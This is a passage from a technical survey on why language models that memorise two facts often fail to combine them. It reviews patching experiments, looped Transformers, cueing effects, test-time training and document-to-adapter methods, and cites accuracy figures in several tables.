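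### Moving a vector to another layer

Large models have already been trained on a great deal of text, so the missing-copy explanation may not apply to them. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) looked for where the failure occurs in six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 facts from a biomedical or an academic database. Before fine-tuning, the models could answer at most 6 per cent of questions about such facts.

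In one case, the facts were that the gene IGFBP3 is active in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question was which drug targets the genes active in the embryo. After fine-tuning, the models recalled 97 to 99.8 per cent of the single facts but correctly answered only 5 to 18 per cent of the questions that required combining two facts.

Dai and colleagues then used what they call self-patching, a form of activation patching in which the replacement vector comes from the same question. For the Norvik Glass question, they would copy the vectors at "Ilse Brandt" from, say, layer 21 into layer 14 and run the network from there. If the layer 21 vectors already carry information about her employer, the middle layers can use it on this second pass. The procedure adds no information from outside the model.

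They tried every combination of a source layer and a target layer, and counted a question as recovered if any combination gave the right answer. The table gives the percentage of chained questions answered correctly.

| Model | Biomedical: unchanged | Biomedical: best move | Academic: unchanged | Academic: best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 7.8 | 44.0 | 4.6 | 28.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 11.4 | 54.2 | 5.2 | 28.8 |
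| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 12.4 | 50.4 | 6.8 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 10.2 | 31.6 | 8.2 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 12.6 | 40.4 | 6.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 18.2 | 45.8 | 7.2 | 22.2 |

Accuracy rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. This is an upper bound on what such moves could achieve, because the experimenters needed the correct answer to know which move had worked. Some successes could also be luck, since the 3-billion-parameter Qwen has 36 layers and so 1,296 combinations of source and target layer. As a control, Dai and colleagues inserted vectors from an unrelated question, which raised accuracy from 11.4 to only 18.4 per cent. But the control kept each vector in its original layer, which allowed 36 chances per question instead of 1,296, so it probably underestimates the effect of luck.

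Two other checks make it less likely that most of the gain was luck. On questions that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen had failed, moving the vectors at the entity's name scored 0.64, compared with 0.14 for a random position. Vectors taken from the single-fact question also worked, mostly in the same combinations of layers. The useful vector therefore already existed when the model recalled the first fact.

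The results support a routing account, in which the network computes the information it needs, but in a place where the rest of the computation can't use it. They only partly fit the idea that the network finds the bridge entity too late. Moving late vectors back to the middle layers helped, as that idea predicts, but so did moving early vectors forward to the middle layers. In the cases where moving early vectors helped, the useful information was already there early, and the layers in between may have changed it into a less usable form.

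Questions with parallel lookups were again much easier. When asked which gene carries both of two drugs, the models were right 77 to 87 per cent of the time without any patching. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the combined question has the same answer as each single-fact question, so a model can often succeed by recalling just one of the facts.

### What happens after a fact is memorised

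Dai and colleagues also tracked when during training a model became able to answer a chained question, by fine-tuning a fresh copy on only the facts behind that question. With a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen memorised the facts after about 11 epochs. It learned to answer the chained question in only 32 per cent of runs, and in those runs it took about 17 epochs. When training changed all the weights, it succeeded in 61 per cent of runs.

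In runs that eventually succeeded, moving a vector often produced the right answer long before the model could answer by itself. When the facts first became memorised, at least one move gave the right answer in 73 per cent of the runs with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, while the unchanged model gave it in 12 per cent. As training continued, moves over shorter distances began to work, until the model could answer without one. In the other runs, this progress stopped. Dai and colleagues suggest that once the network can recall the facts, the loss becomes too small to change it further.

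If this is right, training needs another reason to move the information. Their remedy adds a second term to the loss, which pulls the vector for the entity's name in a middle layer towards the vector for the same name in a later layer:

L = L_answer + λ · ‖h_middle − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

The late vector is a fixed target, so the extra gradient changes only the layers up to the middle one. λ sets the strength of the term. The method uses only single-fact questions and doesn't require choosing a layer for each test question.

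With λ = 1, accuracy on chained questions rose from 8.5 to 16.6 per cent in the smallest Qwen model and from 9.6 to 18.7 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter one. The two small Llama models gained about 2 percentage points. Recall of single facts stayed at about 98 per cent. Applying the term to the tokens just before the name had no effect, which suggests that the gain came from the content of the name's vector and not just from adding a penalty.

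The remedy still left more than four in five chained questions unanswered. Shi obtained much larger gains, up to 71 per cent, by training the bridge entity's vector towards the original model's vector for it. But Shi's second facts came from pretraining, so the network could already look them up, whereas both of Dai's facts were new. The choice of layer mattered in Shi's experiments too. Aligning the vector at the layer where the second lookup finishes gave 62 to 71 per cent, compared with 57 to 59 per cent at the layer where the lookup starts to read it, because the vector aligned at the earlier layer drifted away again in later ones.

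Failures can also come from problems in more than one layer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines questions that models got wrong even though they had learned each fact. In these cases, the shallow layers contained only weak traces of the entities needed later in the chain, and in the deep layers the final answer was often no more probable than a bridge entity.

### Using the same layers more than once

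If the second lookup fails because each layer runs only once, one solution is a looped Transformer, which sends the text through the same stack of layers several times. In the example at the start of the section, the first pass would find Norvik Glass in layer 4. The second pass would then find the company's location in layer 2, so the network would need only one copy of each fact.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested this on data built like that of Wang and colleagues, with 40,000 facts, 5 per cent of which never appeared in a two-hop question. A four-layer network that ran once scored zero on questions that combined two of those unused facts. When it ran the same four layers twice, it learned to combine them after about 7,000 epochs; with four passes, it took about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer network, which does as much computation as two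 passes through four layers, never learned to combine them.

The looped network learned in three stages. It first memorised the training answers, then answered new pairings of facts that it had practised combining. Once it was nearly perfect on those, it began to use facts it had never practised combining with any other. Looping therefore makes the solution possible, but the network still needs very long training to learn it.

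Kohli and colleagues used activation patching to compare the networks. In the ordinary one, the bridge entity appeared by about layer 5 when the facts had been used in other questions, but only at layer 7 or later when they had not. Wang and colleagues instead found the bridge at layer 5 in both cases. Both groups agree that the ordinary network never completes the second lookup.

A looped network trained on chains of up to 12 facts with eight passes could also follow chains of up to 19 when it ran more passes at test time. Too many passes made its answers worse, especially on longer chains.

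An earlier version of the experiment had seemed far more successful, with networks trained on chains of up to 40 facts apparently solving chains of 80. Activation patching on a 60-step question showed that the answer depended mainly on the last few relations. In that dataset, those relations often nearly determined the answer, regardless of the starting entity. Kohli and colleagues removed this shortcut by rebuilding the data so that no two entities led to the same entity through the same relation.

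Other evidence suggests that looped networks can work through a chain in steps. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) used small classifiers to read the intermediate entities from a network's internal vectors, and found that entities further along the chain became readable in later loops. In one set of examples, the score for the current entity rose from 0.05 to 0.63 and then fell to 0.42, while the score for the next one rose from 0.003 to 0.40. So the network was already retrieving the next entity while it still held the current one.

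### A bridge that the next pass cannot read

Fu and colleagues gave a looped network a harder test. They created two separate worlds, each with 500 entities and 5,000 facts, sharing the same 50 relations. Training included all the facts from both worlds but two-hop questions from only one. With two passes through its layers, the network correctly answered 71.1 per cent of new two-hop questions about the world whose questions were included in training and 8.3 per cent of those about the other.

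This is far worse than the results from Kohli and colleagues, but the tests differ in an important way. In Kohli's data, even if one of an entity's facts had never served as the second step, the entity could still have been a bridge in questions about its other facts, whereas no entity in Fu's second world had ever been a bridge. Fu's training data also had only two questions per fact in the practised world, compared with about seven in Kohli's.

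After one pass, the logit lens gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 in both worlds, and the same layers could recall every individual fact in one pass, so storage was no longer the main problem. But the vector for the bridge was quite different from the one the network uses when the entity's name appears in the input. Their average cosine similarity was 0.33 in the practised world and 0.27 in the other (1 would mean the same direction). The second pass therefore received the right entity in a form it had not learned to use.

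To test this explanation, Fu and colleagues changed the vector between the passes:

h ← (1 − α)h + αe

Here h is the network's vector after the first pass, and e is the normalised input vector of the token that h most strongly predicts. Setting α to 0.1 raised accuracy in the unpractised world from 8.3 to 25.9 per cent. With α at about 0.5, accuracy in both worlds came close to 100 per cent without further training.

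The network's prediction determines e, so unlike Dai's search for the best pair of layers, this change doesn't require anyone to know the answer. It is therefore stronger evidence for the cause of the failure than Dai's search is, though it comes from a much simpler setting. It also supports the output-and-input account from the experiments with two invented facts.

Fu and colleagues' proposed design, DiscoLoop, builds the correction into the network. After each pass except the last, it calculates a probability for every token, averages the tokens' input vectors weighted by those probabilities, and adds the result to the existing vector. This resembles writing "Norvik Glass" in a chain of thought and reading it back, but it happens inside the network and can blend several candidates.

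DiscoLoop answered nearly all questions correctly in both symbolic worlds. When Fu and colleagues wrote the facts as English sentences, it reached about 95 per cent accuracy in the unpractised world, where an ordinary looped network largely failed.

The effect on a large language model is less clear. Fu and colleagues also trained models of 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of web and mathematical text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 per cent on seven general benchmarks, against 49.3 for an ordinary looped model. The gain is small, and the benchmarks don't isolate the ability to combine two facts from training. Kohli and colleagues cite a study of Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, that found little evidence of latent reasoning.

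### When the wording does not retrieve the fact

There are two kinds of explanation for the failures so far. In a storage account, the fact is missing from the layers that need it, or is stored there in a form the lookup can't use. In a routing account, the information is in the network but doesn't reach a place where the next step can use it. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) provides evidence for a third kind, a cueing account, in which the fact is available but the wording of the question doesn't trigger its retrieval.

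Two copies of a 410-million-parameter model trained in two stages. In the first, one copy trained on 1,000 invented capitals only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B". The other trained on the same capitals in five forms, including questions and short entries like "Capital of A: B". In the second, both copies trained identically on 1,000 new capitals, all as statements. The table gives the percentage of the new capitals that each copy produced.

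| Request for a new capital | Earlier training on statements only | Earlier training on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| "The city that is the capital of X is" | 89.5 | 80.1 |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0 | 97.7 |

Since the second stage was identical, the difference must come from what the models had learned before they were trained on these facts. The earlier facts did not need to be true, since a model first trained on capitals assigned to the wrong countries still averaged 68 per cent on the two requests that end in a colon, compared with 1 per cent after training on statements alone. Training four times as long on the new statements did not help with the list-style request in the last row.

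Jang and colleagues traced the failure to the vector immediately before the answer. Inserting this vector from a successful request into the failing "- Capital of X:" request raised accuracy from zero to 96.3 per cent. The reverse replacement reduced accuracy on "The capital of X is" from 99.7 to 2.3 per cent. The weights already held the capital, and the vector determined whether the model retrieved it. The vector was not simply supplying the answer, because one from a request about a different country worked almost as well.

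They also produced the effect by intervening only during training. While the model trained on the ordinary statements, they shifted the vector before each answer towards the vector that a different form of request produces. When they later tested the model without the shift, its accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent after ordinary training. How a model can retrieve a fact therefore depends partly on its internal state when it learned the fact.

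Replacing the vector at the entity's name had no effect in Jang's experiment, although the name was the most effective position in Dai's. The difference may come from the tasks. Jang's requests already contain the name needed for the lookup, and only the wording is unfamiliar, whereas in a two-hop question the network first has to derive the bridge entity from another name.

Jang and colleagues did not test two-hop questions, but cueing could also affect the second lookup in those. A model that learned "Norvik Glass is based in Tromsø" has practised retrieving the city after "is based in", but not while processing a question about someone's employer. This may partly explain why the three Qwen models in Dai's tests answered only 13 to 39 per cent of the chained biomedical questions when they had to write out their reasoning, although they recalled nearly every fact in its trained wording.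 Formatting may also have lowered these scores, because Dai and colleagues counted any response without the label "Answer:" as wrong.

But cueing can't explain all the failures with invented facts. Balesni's models could use both facts when they reasoned in steps, and they had trained on thousands of two-hop questions in the test format.

### How readable a fact is before fine-tuning

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* provides the best support for the storage account in large models. Mehri and Schütze tested which existing facts a model can build on. They took a relation that models already knew, such as the continent of a place, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned a model on some of the places, without mentioning continents, and then asked it about others. A model that had learned "crab"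 for Paris should also give "crab" for Munich.

The experiment covered 70 relations and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze trained a linear classifier to read the original answer, such as Europe, from the model's vector for a place name, and tested it on names it had not trained on. The classifier's accuracy measures how directly the network represents the relation, not whether the model can state it.

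Relations that were easier to read in this way transferred much better to the new labels. Within each model, the correlation between readability and transfer was 0.87 to 0.92. Recall of the original facts correlated less strongly with transfer, at 0.63 to 0.74, and much of that correlation arose because well-recalled relations also tend to be easy to read. The correlation with readability was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for recall, the size of the relation and how often the names occur in pretraining text.

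The models' mistakes also suggest that fine-tuning builds on what a linear layer can extract from the name's vector, even where this differs from what the model would answer. If a model gave Munich the label for Asia, for example, Mehri and Schütze checked whether Asia was among the three answers that the classifier, or the model itself before fine-tuning, ranked highest for Munich. They divided the credit for each mistake among the explanations that predicted it. The classifier's top three received 21.5 per cent of the credit, compared with 8.8 per cent when the mistakes were shuffled. The original model's top three received 11.5 per cent, compared with 7.3 per cent.

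This supports a storage explanation, in which two facts that a model recalls equally well can differ in how usable they are because they are stored in different forms. But the result is only a correlation, because nobody changed how a relation was stored to see whether transfer improved. It is also compatible with a routing explanation, since later layers can easily pick up information that is easy to read at a place's name. The relations came from pretraining and had at least 25 training examples each, so the experiment doesn't show whether readability also predicts what happens to a single new fact like Norvik Glass's location.

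## Updating the weights while reading a long text

The experiments so far tested models after training. A model can also train on a text while reading it, so that each passage changes the weights that process the next. This practice, called dynamic evaluation, is the closest real counterpart to the sequential representation in the theorem by Levine and colleagues. It reliably improves the model's predictions of the text, but without special training it barely helps the model answer questions about facts that have left the context window.

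### The procedure and its history

Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, used a simple version:

1. Cut the document into chunks of 128 tokens.
2. Predict each token of the next chunk, using the current weights and the preceding 2,048 tokens, and record the loss.
3. Take one gradient step on that loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the changed weights until the document ends.
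5. Restore the original weights before starting another document.

The model scores each chunk before training on it, so every recorded loss is for text it has not yet seen. Suppose the Ilse Brandt sentence is in chunk 3 of a long company history and the Tromsø sentence is in chunk 60. The window reaches back only 16 chunks, so the first sentence can affect how the model processes the second only through the weights.

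The method began with recurrent networks. *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues, 2019) applied it to Transformer-XL, a Transformer that also attends to stored keys and values from earlier segments. On Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from 18.1 to 16.4. On a character-level test, the loss fell by about 5 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for an older recurrent network. Transformers thus seem to pick up more of a text's repeated patterns through attention than recurrent networks do without updating their weights, but not all of them.

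Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation*, describe a language model as having two memories. Gradient steps store information in the weights (memory in weights), and attention reads activations in the context window (memory in activations). They tested models of up to 1 billion parameters on 100 books from before 1919, joined into one sequence of 11.8 million tokens. With fixed weights, the average loss was 2.26 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Updating the weights throughout lowered it to 2.23, and also resetting them to their original values at the start of each book lowered it to 2.20. Without the reset, the model often predicted the opening of a new book worse than the fixed model did, because it had specialised in the previous books.

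The updates helped most when the model had trained on few such books. In that case, a window of 512 tokens with updates performed better for the computation used than a window of 2,048. After the model was fine-tuned on 10,000 similar books, the larger window was the better choice. Rannen-Triki and colleagues expected weights to be better at storing style and topic, and context to be better at storing details, but their loss figures could not separate these two effects.

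### Lower loss without better retrieval

Saka measured both. The first test used 32,000 tokens from each of 20 books and Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Weights | Context window | Average loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2,000 tokens | 3.093 |
| Fixed | The full 32,000 tokens | 3.091 |
| Updated while reading | 2,000 tokens | 2.922 |

The updates lowered perplexity from 22.0 to 18.6, while a context window 16 times as long made almost no difference. At the best learning rate, 10⁻², the gain on 20 books rose from 0.171 to 0.219. In a larger run, the updates helped on all 98 books, although they changed the trainable weights by only 0.19 per cent. Saka allowed only the output matrices of the feed-forward parts in the last quarter of the layers to change.

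The second test used questions about long documents. RULER questions require finding items planted in the text, and BABILong questions involve simple facts hidden in it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two models, first with the whole document in the context window and then with only the last 2,000 or so tokens. In the last column, the model had read the whole document before answering, updating its weights as it read.

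| Test | Model | Whole document | End only, fixed weights | End only, updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 84 | 32 | 31 |
| RULER, 16,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 81 | 18 | 18 |
| BABILong, 16,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 39 | 11 | 12 |
| BABILong, 16,000 tokens | Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 23 | 23 |
| Topic of US Supreme Court cases | Qwen3.8-27B | 65 | 40 | 40 |

Across eight benchmarks, the updates recovered essentially none of the accuracy lost by cutting the context. One apparent recovery of 5 points on 60 questions shrank to 1.3 points on 149 questions.

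The eight tests are not equally informative. In HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the passages were still in the prompt, so those tests show only that reading them into the weights first did not help. Updates hardly improve Qwen3.8-27B's loss anyway. The strongest evidence comes from Qwen3-4B on RULER and BABILong, because updates lowered its loss on books by 8 per cent and it still recovered nothing.

The two findings are compatible because retrieval barely affects the average loss. Over 32,000 tokens, a gain of 0.171 nats per token adds up to about 5,500 nats. If the model could recall "Tromsø" at the one place where the text depends on it, raising the word's probability from one in ten thousand to nearly one, it would save 9.2 nats, or about 0.0003 per token. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) also warns that a model can lower its average loss without improving retrieval, and reports the two separately.

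Saka's explanation is that the weights picked up the document's vocabulary, frequent names, formatting and style. These recur across chunks, so their gradients add up, while a fact stated once contributes to only one step. Making "Norvik" and "Tromsø" more likely throughout a company history lowers the loss without connecting the two names. In Chlon and Huang's decomposition, most of the gain would be prior repair, and few of the stored bits would be about any particular answer.

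The explanation fits several measurements. The loss was already lower in the first tenth of a book (2.98 against 3.11), before there was much content to remember. Updating late layers helped most, while updating only the first quarter of the layers made predictions slightly worse. Krause and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that the updates raise the probability of words in the text and of words with similar vectors. But the explanation is still an inference, and measuring which kinds of words became easier to predict would test it more directly.

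The choice of layers may have further hurt performance on two-hop questions. Even if Saka's procedure had stored Ilse Brandt's employer, it would have stored it in late layers, where Feng, Russell and Steinhardt found that a new fact was of little use as the first step in a chain.

### Hybrid models gain little

Qwen3.8-27B and its smaller relative Qwen3.5-4B are hybrids. In three of every four layers, they replace softmax attention with Gated DeltaNet, a kind of linear attention that keeps a matrix S and changes it at every token. Leaving out a factor for forgetting, the rule is

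Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − βₜ (Sₜ₋₁kₜ − vₜ)kₜᵀ

where kₜ and vₜ are the token's key and value, and βₜ is a step size that the layer computes. This is one gradient step on half the squared error of predicting vₜ from kₜ. The network therefore already makes small updates of this kind as it reads, though to a temporary matrix instead of its trained weights.

Saka argues that this leaves little for dynamic evaluation to add. At their best learning rates, the two hybrids improved by only 0.5 and 0.8 per cent, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for three models with softmax attention. At the learning rate that suited Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.5-4B did worse on all 12 books tested. The explanation is plausible, but Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B come from different releases, so differences in training could also contribute to the gap.

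Models that fill in masked text instead of generating text from left to right improved more than either group. Their loss fell by 8 per cent in one case and 17 to 20 per cent in another, though they needed a lower learning rate and a cap on the size of each update.

### Training on a statement or on the behaviour it produces

Saka tested whether repeated training stores a fact better than one gradient step, using 30 facts that contradicted what Qwen3-4B had learned. With a fact in the prompt, the model gave the new answer to a rephrased question 83 per cent of the time. After one gradient step and without the fact in the prompt, it did so 3 per cent of the time, the same as with no training. After 20 passes at a high learning rate, it gave the new answer 100 per cent of the time when the question used the training wording and 50 per cent when the question was rephrased.

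Accuracy also depended on the layout of the question. Qwen3.8-27B answered 78 per cent of rephrased questions correctly when they had the same plain layout as the training text. In its normal chat format, it answered 30 per cent correctly, compared with 80 per cent when the fact was in the prompt. This resembles the cueing failures that Jang and colleagues found in much smaller models.

Repetition also damaged other abilities. After Saka trained Qwen3-4B on the 30 facts one after another, the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 86.5 to 48.5 per cent. Much of the drop occurred because the model often left out the marker before its final answer, but accuracy still fell from 86 to 72 per cent under more lenient scoring.

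The alternative is context distillation. Here the model first answers questions with a statement in its prompt, and training then teaches it to give the same answers without the statement. For the Norvik Glass sentence, the questions might ask where the company is or which companies are in Tromsø. Written as a formula, training changes the weights from θ to θ′ so as to minimise

KL( p_θ(answer | question, text) ‖ p_θ′(answer | question) )

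averaged over many questions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Saka tested this with hidden rules about three whole numbers. With a rule in its prompt, Qwen3-8B judged whether new sets of numbers fitted, and Saka then trained it to repeat these judgements without the rule (distillation). The score is the probability that the model ranks a fitting set above one that does not fit, so guessing gives 0.5. Over 100 games, each with a hidden rule, the model scored 0.54 without the rule, 0.84 with it in the prompt and 0.83 after distillation. In a smaller test, the model scored 0.50 after 20 passes of ordinary training on the text of the rule, although it could recite the rule perfectly.

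Distilling a rule changed the mathematics score by no more than 1.5 points, compared with 38 points after training on the repeated facts. The comparison is uneven because distillation taught one rule to an 8-billion-parameter model, and the other experiment taught 30 facts to a model half that size. Distillation also used many labelled examples, while ordinary training used only the statement itself. Still, the results agree with the experiments on generated inferences.

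### Training a model to use its own updates

Saka's models had no preparation for changing their weights while reading. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) trained models for exactly that. Let ℓₜ(W) be the loss on the t-th piece of a text with weights W. Ordinary training looks for starting weights W₀ that minimise the sum of ℓₜ(W₀). Tandon and colleagues instead minimise

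Σₜ ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁), where Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

The inner loop updates the weights as the model reads. The outer loop, which runs only during training, adjusts W₀ so that those updates help with later text. It has to compute how the result of a gradient step depends on the weights before the step, which requires gradients of gradients.

They first showed the effect in a Transformer with no attention, which predicts each token from the previous one alone. Updates helped only slightly when the model started from ordinary weights, but when it started from weights trained to be updated this way, they brought it almost level with full attention on sequences of 128 tokens. How much a gradient step on one passage helps with the next therefore depends heavily on whether earlier training prepared the network for it.

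Their main model has 3 billion parameters and an attention window of 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it updates feed-forward weights in the last quarter of its layers. It had a lower loss than a Transformer with full attention at every length tested, up to 128,000 tokens. Without updates, a model with the same window did worse than full attention on long books. Saka's finding that a longer window gave no benefit may therefore hold only for Qwen3-1.7B or for the books used in that test.

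Much of the advantage is on early tokens, and some appears even before the first update, so not all of it comes from remembering the text. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights can specialise in the current passage because later updates will adapt them to what follows, whereas fixed weights have to suit the whole text.

Exact retrieval showed no such advantage. The table gives the share of tests in which each model found a pass-key hidden in a long text. The last column gives the calculated share of the text that fits in an 8,000-token window.

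| Length of text | Full attention | 8,000-token window | The same window with updates | Share of text in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 32,000 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 64,000 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 128,000 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The last three columns nearly match, as they would if the model found the pass-key only when it was in the window. Tandon and colleagues interpret this to mean that the updates compress the text and leave out details that seem irrelevant. A pass-key is deliberately irrelevant to the surrounding text, so the test may underestimate how well the weights would retain a company's location from a history of that company.

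The method reads 128,000 tokens 2.7 times faster than full attention because the work per token stays constant as the text grows. But training was 3.4 times slower at 8,000 tokens, the length at which most pretraining takes place.

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, had more success with retrieval. Instead of taking a gradient of the final prediction loss, their update adds outer products to the output matrix W of a feed-forward part:

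W ← W + η Σₜ v̂ₜzₜᵀ

Here zₜ is the vector entering that matrix at token t, and v̂ₜ is a vector built from the tokens around it, including later ones. For "Norvik Glass is based in Tromsø", the update would store an association from the vector at "in" to information about "Tromsø". The rest of the network learns to work with these updates during training.

Models with 4 billion parameters were trained with and without the method, then tested on RULER with texts of 8,000 tokens. Updates raised the score from 9.9 to 26.8 per cent for a model with a short attention window, and from 38.1 to 43.8 per cent for one with full attention. An existing model, Qwen3-4B-Base, was also trained with the method on about 35 billion further tokens. On texts of 128,000 tokens it scored 77.0 per cent, compared with 74.8 for a copy given the same training without updates.

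So trained updates can recover part of what a short window loses. It isn't clear why these models retrieved more than Tandon's, since the models, windows and tests all differ. Storing pairs is not enough by itself, since an earlier pair-storing method tested by Tandon and colleagues found the pass-key in 1 per cent of the longest texts. That method took its key and value from the same token, so it did not directly store what came next. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) treats what the update should store as the main open design question, and uses the network's own vector at the next position.

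### Turning a document into a reusable memory

Preparing a memory of a document in advance can be worthwhile when many people ask about it. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich et al., 2025) keeps the model's weights fixed and uses gradient steps to train a small key-value cache. To produce the training data, the model reads pieces of the document and generates questions and answers about them. Context distillation then adjusts the cache until the model answers without the text as it would with it.

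Averaged over the benchmarks, these caches matched the quality of having the text in the prompt with 38.6 times less memory. They also let a server produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second at peak. A cache trained on the document with ordinary next-token prediction could reproduce the text almost perfectly but was poor at answering other kinds of question. Preparing a cache for one document and an 8-billion-parameter model took about half an hour on eight H100 processors.

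The same training can be used to update a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. Eyuboglu and colleagues found this less effective than training a cache of the same size. Larger adapters also damaged unrelated knowledge more. Accuracy on a general test fell from 54.7 to 45.3 per cent as the adapter grew, but only to 54.3 per cent as the cache grew. One likely reason is that an adapter changes how the model processes every input, while attention can give an irrelevant cache entry almost no weight.

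Caches trained separately can also work together. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a cache on each of four companies' annual reports, then loaded two at a time and asked questions that needed both reports. The model predicted the reference answers better with both caches than with either alone. For the Norvik Glass pair, this would mean training one cache on the staff page and another on the register entry, and letting attention combine them when someone asks the question. The evidence is limited, because the test measured the probability of the reference answers, and the comparison with ordinary prompting used shortened reports because the full ones didn't fit in the window together.

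Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, remove most of the preparation time. They train a second network on many documents to produce an adapter directly, so a new document needs no gradient steps. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, a model with this adapter reached 82.5 per cent of the score it gets with the passage in the prompt. The next table compares methods on 2WikiMultihopQA, using Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters).

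| Method | Score relative to text in the prompt | Preparation time | Extra memory for preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 90.1% | 40 s | 7.8 GB |
| Doc-to-LoRA, all layers at once | 85.7% | 0.2 s | 11.5 GB |
| Doc-to-LoRA, one layer at a time | 84.4% | 0.6 s | 3.8 GB |
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 74.5% | 465 s | 59.9 GB |
| Distillation on 5 generated questions | 70.4% | 73 s | 79.4 GB |

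The first row is an upper reference point, since nobody knows the question in advance. Distillation would probably overtake Doc-to-LoRA with hundreds or thousands of generated questions, but Charakorn and colleagues note that it would also take much longer. A model with an adapter needed less than 50 MB of extra memory while answering, however long the text, whereas the same model needed over 12 GB with a text of 128,000 tokens in the prompt.

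Gemma 2 has a context window of 8,000 tokens and some of these texts had up to 32,000, so the in-context score is a weak baseline. The method also received the articles for each question together, as one text, so the result is little evidence about combining documents compiled separately.

The system did poorly with several separate documents. In *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis*, Derehag (2026) tested the released version on SQuAD, scoring answers by word overlap with the correct one. With one document, the system scored 0.755, while the model with the text in its prompt scored 0.882. With the adapters of eight documents added together, the system scored 0.198, while the model with all eight texts in its prompt scored 0.870. Only one of the eight contained the answer, so this tested whether the system could ignore irrelevant documents. As in the linear layer that Irie and colleagues studied, the network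 can't leave out the irrelevant terms of a sum. Joining facts from two documents could be even harder.

Even with one document, the adapter often stored the right words without the right connections. Derehag looked at questions that the model answered correctly when it could read the passage but missed when it had the adapter instead. In 46 per cent of these cases, the wrong answer was the correct answer to another question about the same passage. For example, a model with an adapter for a page about Norvik Glass might give the founder's birthplace when asked for the company's location.

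In a test of notes about users, compiling all of a user's notes into one adapter worked as well (39.1 per cent correct) as giving them as text (39.0 per cent). Compiling the notes separately and adding the adapters gave 27.4 per cent, and scaling each adapter down raised this to 38.7 per cent. But most of the memory stayed in the prompt as text, so the adapter saved only about 14 per cent of the tokens. With four documents per user, the adapter ran at 0.8 times the speed of ordinary prompting for one user and up to 1.66 times for sixteen.

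*Doc-to-Atom* (2026) compiles a document into small units and chooses among them for each question, to reduce the interference. As with retrieval, choosing the right units is difficult when the question doesn't name the bridge entity.

An adapter may work best as a supplement to the cache. In *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026) gradually deleted a document's keys and values and measured how much an adapter for the same document helped. The adapter added little while most of the cache remained, but recovered 13 to 21 points on a measure of overlap with the correct answer once the cache was gone. As in the other experiments, adapters trained on questions and answers did much better than adapters trained to predict the raw text.

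## Released models joining facts from pretraining

Most people use a language model as released, without further training, so everything it can recall comes from its original training. A well-known fact may have appeared there thousands of times in different wordings. This should make such facts easier to combine than the invented pairs in the fine-tuning experiments, which models could recall but usually could not combine without writing out the steps. Success with released models is also harder to interpret, because outsiders rarely know which facts appeared in the same training example.

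### When the person and the answer appear together

Suppose a model names the right country when asked who hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It may have recalled the year, 1984, and then the host. But many web pages mention her together with the United States, so the model may have learned to associate the two and answered without using the year. Its correct answer would then not be evidence that it joined two facts. A model can also guess, since the United States is a common answer to questions about countries.

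Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the two steps inside the network instead of judging the answers. They gave Meta's LLaMA-2 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. To test the first step, they used the logit lens to check whether the vector at the end of the description gave "Stevie" a higher score when the song was "Superstition" than when it was "Thriller". To test the second, they changed that vector to raise the score for "Stevie" and checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

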